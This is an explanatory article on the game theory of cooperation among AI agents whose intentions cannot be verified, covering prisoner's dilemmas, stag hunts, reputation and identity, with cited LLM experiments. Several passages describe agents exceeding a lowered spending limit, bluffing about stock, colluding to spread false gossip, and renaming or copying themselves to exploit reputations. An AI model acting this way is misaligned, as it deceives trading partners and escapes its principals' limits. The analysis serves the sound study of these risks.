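# Cooperation between AI agents that cannot verify each other's intentions

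## When cooperation pays if the partner's intentions are hidden

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by planning, using tools, exchanging messages and adjusting its actions to the results. Most agents now in use are LLM agents, in which a large language model does the planning. An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. When agents with different principals meet, each often has to choose between cooperating (taking the action that serves both sides if both take it) and defecting (taking the one that protects or benefits itself at the other's expense). The choice is hard because neither agent can inspect the other's intentions. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides tools for analysing this choice, most of them developed decades before LLM agents.

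*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sends an agent into an online marketplace to buy server hardware by bargaining with suppliers' selling agents. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though the suppliers still send humans. In the paper's example, the company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. But the agent read its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. No one lied, but the selling agent had no way to see that the buying agent's authority had changed. Once the selling agent has shipped goods because of the deal, the buyer cannot reverse that step alone.

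Things can go wrong even between two agents that mean well. Suppose now that each also has a reason to hold back. A selling agent could set stock aside before payment, and a buying agent could reveal how much it needs. Both gain if both do this, but either may benefit from letting the other go first.

### What one agent cannot check about another

Reid and colleagues call the general condition cross-organisational opacity. A company cannot examine the design, configuration or running state of the agent it is dealing with, and each company keeps its own logs internally. Several different things are therefore hidden, and some are much easier to find out than others.

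The partner's goals are probably the hardest thing to verify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an agent's objectives to its pretraining, reinforcement learning, instruction-tuning, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories, a mixture that no human fully observes. So even the partner's principal may be unable to vouch for it. A supplier can promise fair dealing in good faith while its agent interprets "get the best price" as permission to bluff about stock levels.

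Instructions are simpler, since a system prompt is only text, but that text is normally private, and a few words can change an agent's behavior a lot. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) gives the example of a language model choosing between a risky joint hunt and a safe solitary one. With the line "You are risk averse" added to the prompt, the sample answer is the safe hunt, and a partner would see that choice but not the line. An instruction to seek risk might lead the model to choose the joint hunt instead.

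An agent's goals also don't settle its strategy, the rule by which it picks its moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In ten-round games where each player could profit by betraying the other, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The same models behaved much alike in games of pure coordination. Their scores on capability tests did not predict how cooperative they would be, and the best predictor was the developer. Knowing who developed a partner therefore helps in guessing how it will play, but the next move of a model that cooperates 71.5 per cent of the time is still quite uncertain.

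Competence matters as well, because a partner that tries to cooperate and fails can do as much damage as one that never tried. An agent can at least assess competence by checking the partner's work, although this takes time and money. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much agents verify each other and whether the checking matches the partner's actual reliability. It warns regulators against requiring as much checking as possible, because small models that could not cut back on checking a trustworthy teammate used up their budget and stalled decisions. The teammate in that experiment followed a fixed script, whereas a partner with something to hide might work carefully while someone is checking and carelessly afterwards. A record of good work is therefore weaker evidence about intentions than about skill.

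Finally, an agent may not know whether its partner is the agent it claims to be. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household network problem that leads to a visit from the FBI. Seventeen copies of one assistant, several cheaper agents and an outside service were all involved, but the cheaper agents have since vanished, and nobody claims the one agent that approved the illegal connection. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires agents that work across organisations to have an identifier that a stranger can verify, a way to check which model and prompt are running, and a trail from every action back to its source. The threats it lists include stolen certificates, a swapped model and tampering with an agent's system prompt.

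If such schemes work, they will show who an agent is and could go some way towards showing what instructions it has been given, but a certified agent running a certified prompt can still decide to withhold cooperation from its partner. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of schemes that record agents' credentials on shared tamper-resistant ledgers, lists ownership, role, declared capabilities and permissions among the things a network can verify. The ledger cannot establish whether a language model's reasoning is correct or whether the information it retrieves is true.

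Asking an agent about its intentions is an unreliable way to learn them, partly because of how LLM agents are built. In older agent software, programmers wrote an agent's beliefs and goals down explicitly, and a query returned what the program had stored or could deduce. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast that "glass box" with a language model, which answers by generating a plausible continuation of the text before it. The model answers "do you intend to honour this deal?" in the same way, with no stored intention to look up. Even a sincere answer can mislead because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in two companies' systems.

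The other reason, which applies to humans too, is that a cheat can use cheap talk as easily as an honest partner can. Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play a game that rewarded betrayal. One player in each pair first sent a written note about what they intended to do. Senders announced cooperation 79 per cent of the time, but players cooperated only about 10 per cent of the time. Receivers evidently expected this, since they hardly ever cooperated either.

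### Two games

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what is at stake, as two small games show. Formally, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values the result, counting everything it cares about. A belief is a probability, and *p* is the probability a player assigns to its partner cooperating.

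In the prisoner's dilemma, each number pair gives the player's own payoff first and the partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, a player expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so a player loses 1 by cooperating even if it is certain what its partner will do. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

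The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's picture of hunters surrounding a deer. Each must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed, and each may be tempted away by a passing hare. The payoffs used here come from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990):

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

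If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag, the cooperative move, has an expected payoff of 9*p*. Hunting hare has an expected payoff of 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good when 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 7/8. An agent that is 80 per cent sure its partner will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, even though it prefers a joint stag hunt to any other outcome. The threshold is so high because hunting stag alone forfeits 7, while hunting hare when the partner hunts stag forfeits only 1.

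The philosopher Brian Skyrms writes in *The Stag Hunt* that individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt the rational choice depends on what a player believes about the other. Skyrms's hare hunter earns the same whatever the partner does. In Aumann's version, the hare hunter earns 1 more if the partner hunts stag, so even a player set on hunting hare wants its partner to believe it will hunt stag. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives neither player any information.

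Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has three: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each randomises and hunts stag with probability 7/8. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) explains that an agreement among players who cannot bind themselves must at least be an equilibrium, or some player will have a reason to break it. But equilibrium also requires the players' expectations of each other to agree and be correct, which is hard for two agents that have just met. According to *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* (Crawford, 2017), expectations could come to match through long experience of similar games, or through reasoning, which requires strong assumptions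 about what the players know of each other's beliefs. Agents from different companies may have neither the experience nor grounds for the assumptions.

### What better information is worth

Suppose a player in the stag hunt puts the probability *p* that its partner will hunt stag at 0.8. Its expected payoff is 7.8 from hunting hare and 7.2 from hunting stag, so it hunts hare. If it could see its partner's move before choosing, it would make the same move, getting 9 when the partner hunts stag and 7 when the partner hunts hare. Its expected payoff would then be 8.6, which is 0.8 higher than without that information.

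In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the partner's move in advance does not raise the player's expected payoff. The player again believes there is an 80% chance that the partner will cooperate. Defecting earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects, so a player who cannot see the partner's move defects and expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A player who can see the move defects in either case, so its expected payoff is also 2.6.

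Real checks are imperfect, and the stag hunt shows how good one has to be. A belief of 0.8 that the partner will hunt stag means odds of 4 to 1, and the threshold of 7/8 means odds of 7 to 1. To raise the belief to the threshold, a pass must be at least 1.75 times as likely from a stag hunter as from a hare hunter. If 95 per cent of stag hunters and 20 per cent of hare hunters pass, a pass raises the belief to 0.95, and the agent should hunt stag. If 60 per cent of hare hunters pass instead, the belief rises only to about 0.86, and the agent should still hunt hare.

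In the stag hunt, information is enough if it is good enough and both sides have it. Anything an agent learns about its partner, from a record, a credible message or the partner's code, may change which choice is better for it. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting keeps its advantage of 1 whatever the agent learns about its partner. Language models differ in whether they act on that advantage. In the last round of Affonso's ten-round games, when nobody could punish a defection any more, Gemini 3 Pro always defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time. For an agent that does act on the advantage, something else has to outweigh it. A contract can change the payoffs, and if the agents expect to meet again, defecting now can lower the defector's later payoffs. The two choices may also be linked, as when one program reads the other and responds in kind, or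 when an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a very similar partner will do. Or the agents may value each other's success, in which case the payoffs in the table no longer describe what they want.

Outside a laboratory, no one tells the agents which game they are playing. The buying agent and the selling agent may be in a stag hunt if both principals care mainly about a smooth delivery, and in a prisoner's dilemma if either would take a one-off gain. An agent that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma loses a good deal because it is too suspicious. If it mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, it gets 0 and its partner gets 3.

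### Why the safe choice tends to win

Because both-stag and both-hare are equilibria, the theory so far does not determine which to expect. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two criteria for comparing them. Both-stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that everyone is better off there than in the other equilibria. Both-hare is risk-dominant, meaning roughly that hare is the best reply to a wider range of beliefs about the partner. In Aumann's game, stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 7/8. A player who has no idea what its partner will do, and so puts *p* at one half, expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare.

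Harsanyi and Selten originally used payoff dominance as one criterion for selecting the equilibrium. Charness reports that in 1995, after further thought about Aumann's argument, Harsanyi proposed using risk dominance alone.

Charness's experiments mostly support this for people who cannot talk first. When students played Aumann's game for pesetas, over ten rounds with partners reshuffled each time, they chose stag 29 per cent of the time. Both players chose stag in 17 per cent of pairings, and both chose hare in 60 per cent. At those rates, stag earns about 2.6 on average and hare about 7.3, so hare was the better choice. In another version, a lone stag hunter received 5 instead of 0 (on the scale used here), which lowers the threshold for choosing stag from 7/8 to 2/3. Stag choices rose to 40 per cent, still well below the threshold, and the increase was not statistically significant in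 the test that allows for members of the same group influencing each other. Across all versions, the share of stag choices fell over the ten rounds from 55–60 per cent to 35–40 per cent.

Crawford explains the choice of hare without equilibrium reasoning. Suppose people imagine a partner who picks at random and choose the best reply, which is hare. Someone who thinks one step further expects a partner who reasons this way, so they pick hare too, and the same holds at each further step.

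Adding partners makes cooperation riskier. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) studies hunts with many players, in which the payoff from the risky strategy rises as more players choose it. In the harshest case, the stag escapes unless every player hunts it. With Aumann's payoffs and four partners who each hunt stag independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 0.967 before hunting stag is worthwhile. A workflow that links agents from five companies may therefore require more confidence in each agent than two agents dealing directly would need in each other.

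Several theoretical results also support predicting the risk-dominant equilibrium. When players adjust to experience and occasionally make random mistakes, those mistakes tend to move the whole population to that equilibrium over the long run. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies stag hunts among LLM agents with corrupted messages, reviews this work and cautions that the theorems assume players update their beliefs in particular ways, which nobody has established that language models do. Risk dominance is a reasonable first guess about how wary strangers will play, but it is a weaker prediction for models whose readiness to cooperate varies as much as Affonso found.

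### Partners of unknown type

So far *p* has been a single, arbitrarily chosen number. In practice it depends on what kind of agent the partner is and what kind of agent the partner thinks it is facing. The second dependence creates an infinite regress, which Harsanyi (1967) described in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Player 1's choice depends on what it expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what it thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on.

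Harsanyi dealt with this by imagining that chance moves first. Before the game, a lottery draws each player's "type" from a set of possible types. A type specifies everything relevant about a player: its payoffs, its resources and what it knows. Each player learns only its own type, but both know the lottery's odds. From those odds, each can work out its beliefs about the partner, its beliefs about the partner's beliefs, and so on. This turns a game in which the players lack facts about the rules into an ordinary game with a hidden first move, to which ordinary methods apply.

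Harsanyi showed that uncertainty about payoffs can represent more than hidden motives. It can express ignorance of what physical results an action will have, of how the players value those results, and of which actions a player has available. For LLM agents, the first would cover a partner's competence, the second its goals, and the third any tools it has not disclosed.

Suppose 80 per cent of the agents in a population are ordinary, with the stag hunt payoffs above, and 20 per cent have a hidden instruction always to hunt hare. Even if every ordinary agent hunts stag, an ordinary agent can be only 80 per cent confident of meeting a stag hunter. That is below the 7/8 needed to make hunting stag worthwhile, so ordinary agents won't cooperate even with each other. If only 5 per cent of agents have the hidden instruction, cooperation is possible but not certain, because an ordinary agent must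 still expect other ordinary agents to hunt stag at least 92 per cent of the time.

In the first population, proof about only one agent does not lead to cooperation. If agent A obtains proof that agent B is ordinary, while B learns nothing about A, B still gives A at most an 80 per cent chance of hunting stag. B therefore hunts hare, and A, who can follow B's reasoning, hunts hare too. For verification to help here, B needs evidence about A as well, and each must have reason to think that the other has been reassured. This matters for schemes such as those in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, because a certificate that only the larger company can demand from the smaller one may produce less cooperation than its designers hope.

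In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player with the payoffs in the table gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever type of partner it faces, so none of these refinements changes its best choice.

Harsanyi's model depends most on the assumption that everyone knows the odds in the lottery. Harsanyi treated this assumption separately and extended the theory to players whose estimates are inconsistent with each other. The assumption is hard to meet for present-day agents because the population keeps changing. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over four generations. An agent that formed its expectations on one generation would be badly wrong about the next, and two agents that formed theirs at different times could each be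 right about a different population.

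## Repeated dealings and reputation

An agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma played only once gains 1 point and risks nothing. If it will meet the same partner again, it may lose that partner's cooperation in later rounds. Game theorists call it direct reciprocity when each player answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

How high the price is depends on how likely tomorrow is. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (the running dilemma from here on), and let *d* be the chance, after each round, that another follows. Suppose both players retaliate permanently, which means that they cooperate until the partner defects once and then defect in every later round. Counting the present round, they expect 1/(1 − *d*) rounds, so continued cooperation, at 2 a round, is worth 2/(1 − *d*). A player who defects now gets 3, and then 1 in each later round,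 of which it expects *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, or *d* ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains the player 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the player expects at least one later round on average.

The prospect of later dealings encourages cooperation only if whoever chooses the move cares about them. A company may start a buying agent for one purchase and shut it down afterwards. The company will still deal with the supplier again, but the agent will take that into account only if its instructions or training lead it to.

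### Adding doubt about the partner

Permanent retaliation works between two players who both use it, but an agent meeting a stranger cannot know that the stranger does. Suppose the partner is a reciprocator with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, and let *d* be 0.8. The players then expect five rounds, four of them after the first. The agent can defect throughout, or it can open with cooperation and continue only if the partner cooperated too. Its expected totals are:

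| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Open with cooperation | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Always defect | 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

Opening with cooperation is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*. Constant defection is worth 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 2*p*. The agent should therefore open with cooperation when *p* exceeds 1/4. For other values of *d*, the threshold is (1 − *d*)/*d*. It falls to 1/9 at *d* = 0.9 and rises to 1 at *d* = 1/2, where the agent would have to be certain of its partner.

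The table has the structure of a stag hunt. Repetition has made an agent's best choice depend on how likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate, which made no difference in the one-shot game. The agent can also be far less confident of cooperation than the 7/8 required in Aumann's version. If it has no idea what its partner will do, so that *p* is one half, it should cooperate whenever *d* is above 2/3. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so two agents that each expect the other to defect will both defect.

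### When both sides know the last round

The argument so far holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know, each defects in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what follows, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People in experiments often cooperate for a long time anyway. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish, fully rational players may do the same if there is a little doubt about whether one of them is selfish. Suppose one player, Column, believes that the other, Row, is almost certainly selfish, but allows a small probability *q* that Row can only play tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. If a selfish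 Row defects while Column cooperates, it gains one extra point but reveals that it is selfish, and both then defect until the end. With many rounds left, Row would lose more from the end of cooperation than it gained by defecting, so it imitates tit-for-tat. Column can follow this reasoning, so it cooperates even though it thinks Row is probably selfish, because both kinds of Row behave alike for the time being.

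The proof gives a bound on how long this lasts. With the payoffs of the running dilemma, a selfish Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 8/*q* + 2 rounds remain, which is 82 rounds if *q* is 0.1. In any equilibrium that both players could not improve on together, nobody defects while more than 83 rounds remain, so a game of 1,000 rounds would have at least 917 cooperative ones. The bound does not depend on the length of the game. It is loose, as Kreps and colleagues note, and does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game with *q* at 0.1.

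Cooperation can survive even when one player knows that the other is selfish. Suppose Column knows that Row is selfish, but Row is unsure whether Column knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because it profits from the pretence. The kind of doubt matters more. If the only uncertainty is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. If each player has that doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. A partner that may be following a fixed rule of reciprocity is therefore more useful than one that may merely enjoy mutual cooperation, and a principal can give its agent such a rule in one sentence of its prompt.

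Doubt about the length of the game also helps cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow it. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested human players, varying both their ability to build a reputation and their belief that the opponent might be irrational or altruistic. The players' responses strongly supported the prediction of Kreps and colleagues.

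### Starting small

An agent that puts the chance of a reciprocator at 0.1, below the threshold of 1/4, should not open with cooperation at full stakes, but it can if the first deal is small enough. Suppose the payoffs in the first round are a fraction *s* of the normal ones, with *d* at 0.8 as before. Against a reciprocator, opening with cooperation earns 2*s* + 8 and constant defection earns 3*s* + 4, so cooperating earns 4 − *s* more. Against a constant defector, cooperating earns *s* less. Cooperating is therefore the better opening when *p*(4 − *s*) > (1 − *p*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* < 4*p*. At *p* = 0.1, the agent does better by cooperating if the first deal is under 40 per cent of full size.

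For any *p* above zero, some first deal is small enough. The economist Joel Watson reached a similar conclusion in a more general model, where each partner is unsure of the other and the two jointly set the stakes. In the best equilibria, partners generally start with small stakes and raise them over time. Cooperation between good partners is then viable no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

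One objection is that a cheat will behave well in the trial and defect when the stakes are high. Whether the cheat gains by this depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose a partner expects to leave soon, so that each further round has only a 0.4 chance of happening. If the stakes go from *s* to *t*, defecting now instead of next round gains it *s* and loses it an expected 0.4 × 2*t*. It therefore defects now if *s* is more than 0.8*t*, that is, if the stakes grow by less than a quarter. If they jump from 40 per cent to full size, it does better by waiting.

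Countries usually agree to arms reductions and troop withdrawals in phases, according to a research grant summary on Grantome, because a huge first step would be disastrous for a side that kept its word when the other did not. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) analyses trial orders and pilot projects that firms place with suppliers in developing countries. The buyer wants to find out whether the supplier is able to complete a large project, which a trial tests better than it tests goodwill.

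### Mistakes and forgiveness

An agent may intend to cooperate and fail because a message arrives late or a tool returns an error, but its partner sees only a defection. If each player's move flips by accident 10 per cent of the time, both moves come out as intended in 81 per cent of rounds. Two players that respond to any defection by defecting forever therefore stop cooperating after about five rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players do somewhat better, but each answers an accidental defection with a deliberate one, so they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern. Over a long series, all four combinations of moves come up equally often, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5.

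A player can shorten these feuds by forgiving some defections. Suppose it forgives each one with probability *g* and retaliates otherwise. If *d* is 0.8 and there are no accidents, an opponent that always defects earns 3 in the first round and an average of 1 + 2*g* in each of four later rounds, for a total of 7 + 8*g*. An opponent that always cooperates earns 10. The player can therefore forgive up to three defections in eight before exploiting it becomes profitable.

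Reports conflict on how forgiving language models are. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fontana and colleagues that found earlier models especially forgiving compared with people. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) cites a finding by Akata and colleagues that models are unforgiving after a defection. Both findings may well hold for the models studied, since models differed widely in Affonso's tests.

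*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) is the fullest test of the effect of accidental moves. Four models each wrote plain-language strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral, and a model from the same developer turned them into code. Each model's strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10 per cent chance that a move would flip. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents, in which higher-scoring attitudes spread until one took over, and ran each condition 500 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude won, for strategies that the models wrote in response to a direct request.

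| | Equal numbers at start | Equal, with accidents | Eight of twelve aggressive at start | Eight aggressive, with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive attitude would win 33 per cent of runs from an equal start and 67 per cent from an aggressive majority. Without accidents, cooperative and neutral strategies did much better than chance, even from a minority. With accidents, they lost most of their advantage. The experiment measures how well each kind of strategy does when a model is told to write it, but not which kind the model would write without that instruction. It used only one set of 75 strategies for each combination of model and prompt.

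Keeping the same partners may help language models less than the theory suggests. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, either in fixed networks or in a well-mixed population. The models tended to cooperate more in the mixed population, whereas people cooperate more with fixed neighbours.

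### Reputation among strangers

In an open marketplace, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. If there is a record of its past conduct, however, its next partner can retaliate on behalf of the last one, which is called indirect reciprocity. *Stern-Judging* credits Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund with the first evolutionary model of indirect reciprocity, although economists had studied it earlier as a way for a community to enforce its rules.

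The standard setting is the donation game, in which a donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. The running dilemma is a version in which each player can give up 1 so that the other gets 2. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an endless series of donations in which agents alternate between giving and receiving and no pair meets twice. If everyone can see every past move, donors can choose to help only agents who have never defected. A donor that helps then gives up *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, while one that refuses keeps *c* and gets nothing later. Helping is worthwhile if the agent values a payoff in the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the same payoff now. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, this threshold is 1/2, the same as for permanent retaliation between two regular partners.

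Real records have gaps. Suppose each later partner learns of a defection only with probability *r*, and cooperates unless it does. In the running dilemma, a cheat then averages 3 − 2*r* in later rounds, instead of the 1 it would get if every partner knew, and honest play is worthwhile only if *d* × *r* is at least 1/2. At *d* = 0.8, news of a defection has to reach at least five partners in eight. This may partly explain why, in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorated drastically when partners varied.

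A first-order record, which lists only what an agent did, can discourage agents from punishing cheats. Suppose agent A cheats someone, and agent B, which knows this, refuses to cooperate with A. B's record now shows a defection too, so agent C, which sees only that record, refuses to cooperate with B. B would do better to cooperate with everyone. Tewolde and colleagues call agents that do this second-order free riders, because they leave the burden of punishing to others.

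A higher-order record also includes whom the agent was dealing with. Under the stern judging rule, an agent earns good standing by helping an agent in good standing or refusing one in bad standing, and earns bad standing by doing the reverse. B keeps its standing, and an agent that goes on helping A loses its own. This requires more information, since judging B requires A's history, and judging A may require the history of A's earlier partners. According to Tewolde and colleagues, there is no consensus on whether records should include this information, and first-order rules seem to describe people's behaviour better.

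*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that standard models also tend to assume everyone judges by the same rule, despite experimental evidence that people's norms vary. Language models' norms may vary too, and these models are starting to act as judges. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, had 21 models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions, then simulated how cooperation would develop among people who followed the resulting norms.

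*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current models are too forgiving as judges to reliably prevent exploitation in the long run. The paper also analyzes a three-player game mathematically. In all 128 stable combinations of norm and strategy that sustain cooperation, a player helps if everyone in the group is in good standing and refuses if anyone is not. Under some of these norms, a population that starts with too many players in bad standing collapses into defection. Norms that give offenders a fair second chance can prevent this. Forgiveness is therefore useful only if an agent has to earn it by behaving well.

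### Gossip

Nobody keeps a complete public record of what agents do to each other. Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents could rely on gossip instead. Their agents played the donation game and were told to maximise their own long-term payoff. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did, but the recipient could broadcast a message about it to everyone, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The study tested eight models, with five repetitions each.

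Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 36 per cent of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8 per cent. With gossip, the rate rose to between 94 and 100 per cent for five models and to between 60 and 73 per cent for the other three, whose results varied a lot between repetitions. When they knew how many rounds there would be, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly defected even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Some of the ordinary chat models still cooperated.

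Agents can benefit from spreading false gossip. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest. In most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped cooperating with agents that had cheated them. When the researchers limited gossip to a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which meant approval.

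This is good evidence that language models can use a reputation system when someone explains the game and tells them to pursue their own interest. It is weaker evidence about agents at work, which receive no such explanation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a model told it is playing a public goods game will probably recognise the game from its training data. But other work is consistent with the gossip experiment. Chen lists several studies in which models form reputations and reciprocate indirectly, including *Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents*, by Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa (2026). *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies agents that develop reputation norms during training.

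A community can also enforce the wrong norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats and anyone who failed to punish cheats. When the prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who punished cheats, apparently because they saw the punishers as disturbing the peace. Even a norm that works well inside a group can harm outsiders. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) shows in a model that reputation within a small group will, under a range of realistic conditions, undermine reputation in a larger one. An example would be selling agents that earn a good reputation among themselves by keeping prices high.

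### Who stands behind the record

All of this assumes that a partner is dealing with the same agent that earned the record. That is mostly true of people and companies, but a principal can rename its AI agent, copy it, give it a new prompt or replace its model, often within minutes.

If agents can change names freely and strangers cooperate with new names, an agent can cheat in every round and earn 3 each time, because its new name carries no record of the cheating. Chen's experiments show that a good record can also lose almost all its effect when the name changes. Eight agents in two groups spent ten rounds dividing points among themselves. Each then had ten points to keep or to share between two agents it had dealt with, one from each group. With group labels hidden but names visible, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the member of its own group 6.58 points more than the other. When the same two agents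 appeared under new aliases, the difference was 0.11.

The usual defence is to make newcomers earn their standing. Suppose established agents defect against every new name in its first round, and the newcomer has to cooperate in that round to be accepted. An agent that cheats and then renames itself gets 3, then 0, and is back in good standing. Honest play over the same two rounds is worth 2 + 2*d*, which is 3.6 at *d* = 0.8, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. But honest newcomers also get 0 in their first round, and the record has to treat defecting against them as justified, which a first-order record cannot do. With some models, agents favour established members even without such a rule. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested, agents gave an established group member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1.

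Copying creates a different problem, because many copies can exploit the same reputation at once. Suppose a company normally runs one agent, with *d* at 0.8, but for a single round it runs *n* copies under the same name. If all of them cheat, the company gains *n* points and then loses 1 point in each of the four later rounds it expects. It comes out ahead if it runs more than four copies. A marketplace could respond by limiting how many deals a name can have open before the results of earlier ones are known. Copying can also help the agents' partners, because if the copies share a model and a prompt, the conduct of one is evidence about the others, and a useful record builds up faster.

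A new prompt can make an agent's record a poor guide to its future behaviour, even if its name and model stay the same. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over in 12 per cent of populations that started with an aggressive majority and had no accidents. When the prompt told the model to criticise and rewrite its strategies first, they took over in 59 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 24 to 65 per cent when the prompt presented the game as an everyday scenario such as a trade negotiation.

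Model updates are less predictable. From an equal start without accidents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced almost the same results as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's models changed much more. When runs started with an aggressive majority, aggressive strategies won 66 per cent of them with ChatGPT-4o and 22 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini. An earlier study of donations, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), found OpenAI's model less cooperative than Anthropic's and Google's, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models Zúñiga Bolívar tested. The studies used different games, so the reversal may not be due to the models alone, but a partner that relied on the older ranking would have been badly prepared for GPT-5.4 Mini.

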